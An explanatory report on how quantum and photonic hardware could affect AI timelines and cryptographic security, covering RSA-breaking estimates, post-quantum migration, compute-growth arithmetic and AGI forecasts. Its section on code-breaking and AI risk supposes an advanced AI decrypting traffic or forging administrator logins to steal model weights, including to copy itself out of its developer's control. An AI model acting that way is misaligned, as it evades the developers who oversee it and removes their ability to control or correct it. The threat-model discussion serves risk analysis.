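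A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different mathematical problem and uses much shorter keys, typically 256 bits. RSA and elliptic curves are mainly used to let two computers agree on a secret key over a public network and to produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program.

Shor's algorithm breaks neither AES, the cipher that encrypts most data once both sides have a key, nor hash functions such as SHA-256. The best known quantum attack on them is Grover's search. In *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking AES with a 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ sequential steps. Even at a microsecond per step, that would take more than 500,000 years.

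But AES doesn't protect a conversation if an attacker can recover the key the two sides agreed on. An attacker can also record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Signatures don't have this problem, since nobody can use a future quantum computer to install a forged update on a device today.

### How the estimates fell

In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking an RSA-2048 key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025, Gidney estimated that it would take fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. His algorithm builds on a method by Clémence Chevignard and colleagues that replaces very large numbers with sets of small remainders. This reduces the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400 but makes the calculation longer.

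Several papers in 2026 went further by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses error-correcting codes that pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones but need connections between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) considers machines whose qubits are individual atoms, which can be moved next to one another but operate slowly. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of qubit as the smaller FeMoco design.

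Elliptic-curve keys take fewer steps to break because they are shorter. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break one in minutes, almost 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
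| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | 1 month |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | 1 hour |

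The lowest figures depend on much better qubits than exist today. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at the cat-qubit company Alice & Bob, assume that a qubit flips between 0 and 1 only about once a century. They acknowledge that even two months between flips would be far longer than anything measured so far. If flips happened about once an hour, an extra layer of error correction would raise the RSA figure to about 45,000 qubits.

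Progress on ordinary superconducting hardware is easier to interpret. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (November 2026) keeps Gidney's hardware assumptions and a million qubits, and reduces the time to 2.66 days. All these figures are for machines that don't exist. Current machines have at most a few thousand physical qubits, and most have far fewer.

Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers, and instead published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. This gained little time, because by June other researchers had openly published a construction that needs similar resources for the main step.

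### How far the migration has gone

Post-quantum cryptography replaces RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with methods based on problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently, and it runs on ordinary computers. NIST, the US standards agency, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, and common software such as OpenSSL, OpenSSH and Java now supports post-quantum methods. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organizations can already switch key exchange at little cost, which protects new traffic from later decryption if someone records it.

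Signatures are harder to replace. A post-quantum signature that follows one of the NIST standards takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature, which is a problem for small devices on slow radio links. Every device that checks signatures also needs an update to accept the new kind, and some can't receive it.

The new cryptographic methods could also turn out to be weak. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. It had already survived two rounds of evaluation, but nobody was relying on it yet.

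AI has since made the migration more urgent. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed the reason: while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery valid but not an immediate threat.

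Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, has moved its target from 2029 to 2027. The companies haven't revealed which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer.

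### What code-breaking would add to AI risk

An advanced AI could use a quantum computer to steal a model's weights. It could decrypt recordings of the weights traveling between data centers if the connection used RSA or elliptic curves to agree on a key. It could also forge an administrator's login to a cloud server and copy the weights directly. An AI might do either to obtain a more capable model, or to take a copy of itself out of its developer's control. Weights that stay on a disk encrypted with AES are safer, as long as the AES key doesn't depend on RSA or elliptic curves. Developers' migration to post-quantum cryptography should close most of these routes for new traffic, but it can't protect recordings already made. Most models lose their value quickly, though one with dangerous abilities would still be dangerous years later.

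Forged signatures could do more damage. Phones, servers and industrial controllers check a signature before they install an update, and many check one again at startup. An attacker who worked out a manufacturer's private key could sign malicious software, and every device that trusted the key would accept it. The attacker would still have to deliver the update, for example by taking over the manufacturer's servers. Power stations, water systems and factories are especially exposed because they keep equipment for decades, and some of it can't switch to a new kind of signature.

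A quantum computer would break these keys slowly. The cat-qubit design could break about 118 RSA keys a year at 3.1 days each, or around 8,500 elliptic-curve keys at an hour each. An attacker would choose valuable keys, so breaking even a few could matter. But an AI would first need access to one of the few machines large enough. If it had to hack into one, it would already have much of the hacking ability that breaking keys was supposed to provide.

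AI systems can also get past security without breaking encryption. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers pointed it at, including several major cryptographic libraries. Those flaws were programming mistakes, which an attacker can use to steal model weights or take over servers however strong the encryption is. Finding and exploiting them takes only ordinary computers, and an AI can search many programs at once. A quantum computer's advantage is that it could break some encryption even when the software has no mistakes. Defenders already know the remedy for that and have begun to install it, but nobody knows which programming mistakes AI will find next.

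## How much sooner could new hardware bring advanced AI?

A one-off gain in computing power saves the time that ordinary growth would have taken to deliver the same gain. If the compute used to train leading AI models grows by a factor of g each year, and new hardware multiplies it by k, then

years saved = ln k / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research institute that Jaime Sevilla directs, puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020. A tenfold gain is therefore worth 2.30/1.61, or about 1.4 years, and a hundredfold gain is worth twice that. If the new hardware makes only half of the cost 100 times cheaper, Amdahl's law reduces the overall gain to 1.98, which saves about five months.

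| Yearly growth in training compute (g) | Years saved by a tenfold gain | Years saved by a hundredfold gain | Years saved if half the cost falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.49 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.75 |

Epoch AI's uncertainty range for g is 4 to 6. The last row shows the result if training compute grew only as fast as the total computing power of newly sold AI chips, which rises 2.5-fold a year. New hardware saves more time when compute would otherwise grow slowly.

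### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that developers switch to the new hardware at once. Nvidia's Blackwell chips show how quickly a switch can happen in good conditions. Sales data from Epoch AI show that Blackwell accounted for 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, when it first went on sale, and 79% a year later. But Blackwell came from the leading supplier and ran existing software. Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times as much computing power per dollar as the best Blackwell chip, yet accounted for less than 3% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. The comparison is favorable to Google because it uses what the company pays its manufacturing partners, not a market price. Still, it shows that offering more computing power per dollar doesn't guarantee a large share of the market.

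A developer that spent a tenth of its hardware budget on chips ten times as cost-effective as the rest would get 1.9 times as much compute, which is equivalent to a little under five months of compute growth.

Delay also reduces the gain, because GPUs keep improving. The computing power a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. A photonic chip that is ten times better value than today's GPUs but takes four years to reach the market would be only twice as good value as the GPUs on sale by then, so it would save about five months instead of 17.

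The formula also assumes that AI progress follows compute, although better algorithms contribute a great deal. It can still hold if compute is replaced with "effective compute", which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) define in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They estimate that this efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 17.5-fold, and a tenfold gain in training compute alone saves only 0.8 years.

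But researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. In the model, A grows at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Hardware that makes training and experiments ten times cheaper would gradually produce better algorithms as well. With the growth rates above, the saving would climb from 0.8 years back towards 1.4, mostly within the first year or so.

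Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. METR, a group that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, 17 months of progress would make it about 5.5 times as long.

As a check, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family use the same algorithms, so the differences come mainly from compute. Multiplying the compute by a given factor lengthened the time horizon by a roughly constant factor, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text instead of giving the larger ones more. The researchers don't consider the test decisive.

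They also applied their model to OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive four years later than under the simple trend. A large hardware gain could shorten that delay, so it would be most valuable if funding started to run out.

### Which trends a new chip would change

| Trend | Growth per year | Could a photonic or analog chip change it? |
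|---|---|---|
| Compute per frontier training run | 5× | Only if it can train models |
| Cost of a training run | 3.5× | Indirectly, by changing what developers choose to spend |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49× | Yes |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | 1.4× | Yes |
| Length of a training run | 1.4× | No |

The energy figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and is older than the rest.

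The second and third rows multiply to roughly the first, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, a quarter of the growth in training compute comes from chips that provide more computing per dollar, and three-quarters comes from higher spending. A photonic chip that made computing ten times cheaper would therefore equal nearly six years of normal chip progress, but only 1.4 years of normal growth in training compute.

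Makers of photonic and analog chips mostly advertise energy savings, but a given percentage cut in energy use matters much less than the same cut in total cost. Epoch AI prices an Nvidia H100 or H200 at $26,000 in 2025. Running one at 700 watts for four years uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $2,000 at 8 cents each. If the chip used no electricity, the cost of buying and powering it would fall by only 7%. By the formula, that would bring advanced AI just over two weeks sooner. Needing less cooling and power equipment would add to the saving, but the purchase price would still be most of the cost.

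Energy efficiency matters far more when a developer's power supply is fixed. If a site can draw only one gigawatt and its owner can afford more chips, chips that use a tenth of the energy per operation allow ten times as much computing.

### The tightest limit in 2026

Chip supply looks like the tightest limit for the industry as a whole. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so developers could evidently use more chips than they have. Chip production depends on how many chips customers ordered and paid for years earlier, as well as on physical limits.

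The leading developers have avoided this limit so far by taking a growing share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. With chips improving at their usual rate, the two companies' compute grows roughly 4.5- to 6-fold a year, while the world's new supply grows 2.5-fold. A company whose compute grew twice as fast as the world's would double its share every year, and could go from an eighth of the total to all of it in three years. Epoch AI expects that the top developers' growth may soon depend more directly on total chip production.

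Money is the next constraint. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up chip production enough to keep the trend going would require dramatic economic changes. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and developers are on course to reach that length around 2027.

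Power is slow to add, but developers have kept adding it. Companies can build a gigawatt data center in about two years, and the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. Individual sites can still run short of power. These figures don't separate memory supply from chip supply, because AI chips come packaged with their memory.

If chip factories are the bottleneck, a new kind of chip would help most by using different production lines. Photonic chips can use older manufacturing processes for their optical parts, and flash-based analog chips could replace some of the fast memory that GPUs need. Either could add to the world's supply of AI chips instead of competing with GPUs for the same production capacity. However, a photonic processor that needs advanced electronics and the same memory as a GPU would face the same shortages.

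### How much better chips contributed from 2012 to 2019

In the GPU years that Mazeika took as a precedent, most of the growth in training compute came from using more chips for longer.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over the long run, which compounds to a factor of 16,000 to 78,000 over seven years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general, a factor of only 7 to 10 over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, better chips accounted for between a sixth and a quarter of the growth in training compute.

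Those figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, so they leave out an important improvement. In 2017, Nvidia added circuits to its V100 chip that multiply 16-bit matrices about eight times as fast as the chip's ordinary circuits handle 32-bit numbers. Counting that gain in full raises the contribution of better chips to between 36% and 45%, still less than spending contributed. This step change is relevant because photonic processors also gain by doing matrix arithmetic at lower precision.

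Two DeepMind game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used far more compute than other systems of their time, mostly to simulate games. Epoch AI leaves them out of its main trend. When it includes them, the best fit is fast growth until about 2018 and then only 3.3-fold growth a year. Some of the apparent surge in the GPU years therefore came from DeepMind's decision to use so much compute on board games.

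This calculation leaves out the biggest hardware gain, the move from ordinary processors to GPUs at the start of the period. In 2012, Google researchers trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 machines. A year later, a Stanford-led team trained a network of the same size on three machines with GPUs. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that convinced many researchers to take neural networks seriously, ran on two graphics cards made for video games. GPUs were already cheap, plentiful and easy to program, unlike today's photonic processors.

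The early successes of GPUs also persuaded companies to spend much more on AI, an indirect effect of the hardware that the formula leaves out. This is the best argument for Mazeika's comparison. But a new chip could hardly increase spending as much today, because another thousandfold increase from nearly $1 trillion a year would bring annual investment to several times the output of the world economy.

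### How forecasting models treat hardware

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative AI. She then projected when a developer could afford that much, based on falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Tom Davidson's takeoff report (2023), published by Open Philanthropy, extended her approach to a period in which AI increasingly automates the economy, including research on software and hardware. In his model, better AI can therefore lead to better chips, which can lead to better AI. *GATE* (2025), a model on Epoch AI's website, also accounts for investment across the economy and how compute is divided between training and inference.

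None of these models has a separate term for a new kind of hardware, so they could represent a photonic chip only as a faster fall in the price of computing. That simplification is reasonable if the chip does the same arithmetic for less money, but it leaves out the possibility that developers would design different kinds of AI for it.

Hardware plays an even smaller role in the best-known current model, from the AI Futures Project. The model takes a projection of the leading developer's compute as an input and simulates how AI speeds up software research. Its December 2025 version left out AI's effect on chip design and production. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), software improvements in the model now take effect only after a simulated training run, which makes compute matter somewhat more.

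The more AI speeds up research, the less time a hardware gain saves. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If progress is twice as fast, a chip that provides the jump in ability that once took 17 months saves less than nine months.

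In the model, the effect of extra compute also depends on where it goes. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this will delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

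Amodei also proposed that developers wait before using each new model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The wait has a larger effect than Anthropic's pretraining delay partly because it applies to every new model, while Anthropic delayed pretraining only once. It also holds back AI systems that would be helping with research, so a chip that sped up only pretraining might save much less time than the formula gives. The comparison isn't exact, because ten times as much compute could produce a better model, not just the same model sooner.

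### Cheaper inference and cheaper training

Most photonic and analog processors offer savings on inference, not training, so their effect should be compared with the fall in inference prices rather than the growth in training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from researchers at MIT, found that the price of reaching a given score on difficult benchmarks has been falling five- to tenfold a year. The causes were competition, better hardware and better algorithms. At that rate, a chip that made inference ten times cheaper would be equivalent to 12 to 17 months of price declines, but it would not create new abilities by itself.

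The systems that a new inference chip has to beat are also improving quickly, producing about 1.8 times as much from the same arithmetic each year. Over the past year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that inference performance can improve much more than a chip's arithmetic speed.

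Cheaper inference could still speed up progress. Developers could let a model reason for ten times as long at the same cost. They could also use the cheaper inference in training. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to make many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. If inference took half the compute in a training run, making it ten times cheaper would make the whole run 1.8 times cheaper and save between four and five months.

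Analog chips that store weights in flash or phase-change memory are poorly suited to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, because the weights keep changing during training. Photonic crossbars would be better suited because they don't store weights. On either kind of hardware, errors would make the attempts slightly different from those the digital copy of the model would have produced, so training would have to allow for the difference.

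Developers could also run more AI agents as researchers, and demand for them is growing very fast. By October, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers used was doubling roughly every month. At that pace, a little over three months of growth would offset the savings from a tenfold fall in price.

Ten times as many agents would not do ten times as much useful research, because they would also need compute to run their experiments. An extension of the model by Whitfill and colleagues includes both, with

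research input = E^(1−α) × L^α

where L is the amount of research labor and α is its importance relative to experiments. If α is one half and AI agents do all the work, ten times as many agents raise the research input by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With the growth rates used above, the resulting improvement in algorithms would eventually save about four months. If experiments are the only bottleneck, α is zero and the extra agents save no time.

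The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more hardware. If this feedback loop is possible, the four-month estimate could be far too low, because the extra agents would help build better agents, which would then take over the research.

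## Will advanced AI arrive before the hardware?

New hardware can bring advanced AI forward only if it reaches the market first. Company leaders expect advanced AI within about three years, and a photonic processor will probably take at least that long to reach volume production. A panel of outside forecasters gives dates around 2050, which would leave plenty of time for new chips and perhaps for useful quantum computers. But each forecast refers to a different milestone.

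### What the AI dates refer to

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets the threshold that is easiest to reach. He defines "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026 he provisionally raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. He expects full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

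Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean something closer to Legg's full version. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Hassabis now expects it in two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. Earlier in 2026 he estimated three to five years, and in April he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck.

OpenAI has a narrower goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says it already has an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

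The late dates come from an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century would push the date by which experts see a 50% chance of AGI to the late 2050s.

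The same panel underestimated the pace of AI progress on a nearer-term question. Its experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and its superforecasters expected this by 2028. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure. If that figure doubles every seven months, it will pass eight hours in early 2027.

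Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If that ratio held for longer forecasts, which is a big assumption, OpenAI's automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2031. These results are a reason to take company leaders' dates seriously, but 18 months is a short period for judging forecasts about 2050.

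### How long new hardware takes

Lumai's optical server ran Llama models in April 2026 and is available for evaluation. The company describes two successors, Iris Aura and Iris Tetra, with an efficiency of up to 100 trillion operations a second per watt. That is about 18 times the rating of Nvidia's H200, which dates from 2024. But if GPU efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year and the successors arrive in 2029, they will be only about three times as efficient as the GPUs of that year.

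A few precedents help to estimate how long volume production might take:

- Google designed its first TPU, an ordinary digital chip, and had it working in data centers within 15 months.
- Nvidia announced its co-packaged optical switches in March 2025 and had the Spectrum-X version in full production 17 months later, on schedule.
- Broadcom delivered its first Bailly optical switches in March 2024 and was still making only limited shipments more than two years later.
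- Lightmatter expected in 2020 to launch a photonic accelerator the following year. It published its processor in *Nature* in 2025, by which time it was concentrating on links between chips.

It therefore seems reasonable to guess that a photonic processor would take two to five years to go from a working system to volume production. For Lumai, that would mean volume production between 2028 and 2031. The two-year figure assumes that factories can make the optical parts without much new equipment and that customers won't have to change their software much.

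Quantum computing companies have also set target dates. IBM expects to deliver its first fault-tolerant system, Starling, in 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *IBM a step closer to building a fault-tolerant quantum computer*). Amazon Web Services and the startup QuEra promise a fault-tolerant machine in the cloud by 2028 (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*).

A fault-tolerant quantum computer can still be small. IBM plans for Starling to run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. The FeMoco calculation and an attack on RSA-2048 each need about 1,400 logical qubits and at least several hundred million operations, so Starling would be too small for either.

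IBM has mostly met its targets for the number of qubits. In 2020 it promised chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and it delivered all three. It then dropped a plan for more than 4,000 qubits in 2025 and turned to smaller, more accurate chips. PsiQuantum once aimed for a million qubits by about 2025 and is still working towards a machine of that size. QuEra's 2024 roadmap set a target of 100 logical qubits for 2026, so its plan with Amazon looks like a delay of about two years.

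Companies have mostly met their target dates when extending something they already made, but missed them when building the first of its kind. IBM's 2029 machine would be the first of its kind, although IBM has already demonstrated some of its main components.

DARPA, the US defense research agency, is independently checking such plans through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. The program aims to determine whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033, which DARPA defines as one whose computational value exceeds its cost. In October, Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in the final stage (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). In that stage, a government team tests whether each design can be built and will work. The program's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, wrote in 2026 that a utility-scale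 machine by 2033 "now seems likely" (DARPA).

His judgment is more credible than a company's roadmap because his team has examined more than 20 companies and says it isn't picking a winner. But a machine that justified its cost by simulating a few valuable materials would meet the definition even if it did nothing for AI.

### Sevilla and Riedel's forecast, six years on

Before these roadmaps existed, Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, tried to predict progress from past data. They took the record number of physical qubits and the record error rate of superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020, and assumed that both would keep improving exponentially. They combined the two into an index called generalized logical qubits:

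index = physical qubits / (4 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(10⁻² / p) + 1)²

Here p is the error rate of a two-qubit operation, 10⁻² is the error-correction threshold, and 10⁻¹⁸ is the target error rate for a logical qubit. If one operation in a thousand goes wrong, the expression in brackets equals 63, so one logical qubit requires 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits.

They counted an index of 1 as proof-of-concept fault tolerance and 4,100 as enough to break RSA-2048:

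| Milestone | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept fault tolerance | 2030 | 2026 to 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | 2050 | 2039 to 2058 |

The near-term forecast is holding up. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and an error rate of about one in a thousand, which gives an index of only 0.025. Helios uses trapped atoms rather than superconducting circuits, but the comparison still shows the rough scale. A machine with 4,000 equally good qubits, which is plausible around 2030, would reach 1. The index is strict, though, because experiments have already shown logical qubits that make fewer errors than physical ones, and many useful calculations can tolerate far more than one error in 10¹⁸ operations.

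The RSA date now looks too late, mainly because the attack has become easier. At an error rate of one in a thousand, an index of 4,100 requires about 16 million physical qubits, while Gidney's 2025 estimate for the attack is under a million. Sevilla and Riedel's medians imply that the index grows about 1.5-fold a year, so a 16-fold cut in the requirement makes the median date six to seven years earlier, moving it from 2050 to about 2043. The designs that need 100,000 qubits or fewer would bring it into the 2030s, if their assumptions about hardware hold.

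Sevilla and Riedel considered their model optimistic because it ignored the trade-off between the number of qubits and their accuracy. They also warned that modest changes to the model greatly shifted the predicted date for breaking RSA. The model did not account for improvement in algorithms and error-correcting codes, which has turned out to matter as much as better hardware.

### Which comes first?

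| Date | AI | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | Minimal AGI (Legg, 65% chance) | |
| 2028 | Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's aim for March) | Fault-tolerant quantum computer in the cloud (AWS and QuEra) |
| Late 2028 to late 2029 | AGI (Hassabis) | IBM's Starling (2029) |
| 2028 to 2031 | | Photonic processors in volume (estimate above) |
| By 2033 | | Quantum computer worth more than it costs (DARPA) |
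| 2047 to 2050 | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's panel) | |

If the company leaders' dates are right, new hardware would come too late to make much difference. A photonic processor that reached volume production in 2029 could do little to speed up the arrival of AGI that same year. Moreno's 95% confidence that advanced AI won't use quantum computing looks safe on these dates. It also looks fairly safe on the later dates, because large language models would still need a quantum algorithm that is currently missing, and more time doesn't guarantee that someone will find it.

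If the panel is right, photonic and analog chips have about 20 years to mature, and hardware would seriously affect timelines. Part of that effect would be direct, because the panel's definition of AGI includes a cost limit. An AI that could do every job but cost 20 times as much as a person wouldn't count as AGI until the cost of inference fell by three quarters. Hassabis's and Legg's definitions include no such limit.

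New hardware could still matter even if AGI arrives by the early dates. OpenAI expects compute to limit research more as AI agents remove other bottlenecks, so a new chip could speed up the step from the first AGI to much more capable AI.

### What AI has contributed to hardware so far

Engineers are already using AI to help design this hardware. In quantum error correction, they have mainly used it to decode the results of the checks. In 2024, Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI published AlphaQubit, a neural network trained to decode first on simulated errors and then on results from a real quantum processor. It made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate existing method, which was impractically slow, and 30% fewer than a faster one. AlphaQubit was too slow to keep up with a superconducting quantum computer, but a successor can process each round of checks in under a microsecond for surface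 codes up to distance 11, which is fast enough.

AI has also shortened quantum programs. DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum treats the removal of resource-intensive T gates as a game and learns by playing it. For multiplication in certain number systems used in cryptography, it found a method similar to Karatsuba's well-known shortcut for ordinary multiplication. It also matched the best human-designed circuits for some parts of Shor's algorithm and of chemistry simulations. This saves researchers time, but it contributes less than the new ideas behind Gidney's estimates.

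Photonic designers face a different problem, because manufacturing rounds off corners and fills in narrow gaps, which changes how light moves through a component. In 2022, a team led from McGill University trained a neural network on microscope images of finished chips to predict these changes in shape, so designers can correct for them in advance. This could reduce the number of failed prototypes, each of which delays work by months.

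The evidence on chip layout is more disputed. Google's AlphaChip places blocks of circuitry one at a time and learns from the length and crowding of the resulting wires. Google reported in 2021 that AlphaChip matched or beat its engineers' layouts in under six hours, and has used it for several generations of TPUs. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that older methods did as well or better in their tests. Google replied that the researchers had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips. Its use in real TPUs shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not how much better they are than the alternatives.

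In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. It also sped up one piece of Gemini's training software by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. A 1% gain in training compute moves an AI forecast about two days earlier. These improvements are useful, but none is yet close to a step change, and AI has become much more capable since most of them appeared.

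### Could AI improve its own chips?

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organization, described three ways AI could speed up its own progress. It could write better AI software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. They argued that each feedback loop could accelerate by itself. If all three ran to their physical limits, effective compute might grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude.

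The argument for the chip-design loop depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces. A study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that transistor density grew about 35% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, while research effort grew about 7%. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of density, so one more doubling of density took only about 15% more cumulative effort (2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15).

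Now suppose AI does all the research, and chips twice as good run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling needs 15% more work than the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 1.15/2, or 57.5%, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next three take about 14, 8 and 4.5 months. An infinite number of doublings would fit into less than five years, so the calculation must leave something out.

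Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H200 uses about 120 million times as much for one multiply-accumulate, but a digital circuit erases perhaps a thousand bits during that operation, so the chip uses closer to 100,000 times the minimum. Ordinary transistors will probably stop improving well before they reach that limit, because they also lose energy through leakage and in their wiring. In 2023, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of the time, which would take about 16 years at 40% a year.

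The other omission is manufacturing time. A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced factory, and engineers then have to test and package the chips. If density and efficiency improve together and only research takes time, the accelerating loop finishes eight doublings in a little under five years. Adding six months of manufacturing to each doubling extends this to more than eight years. Building a new factory takes even longer. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. AI could plan the building and design the machines faster, but people or robots would still have to construct them.

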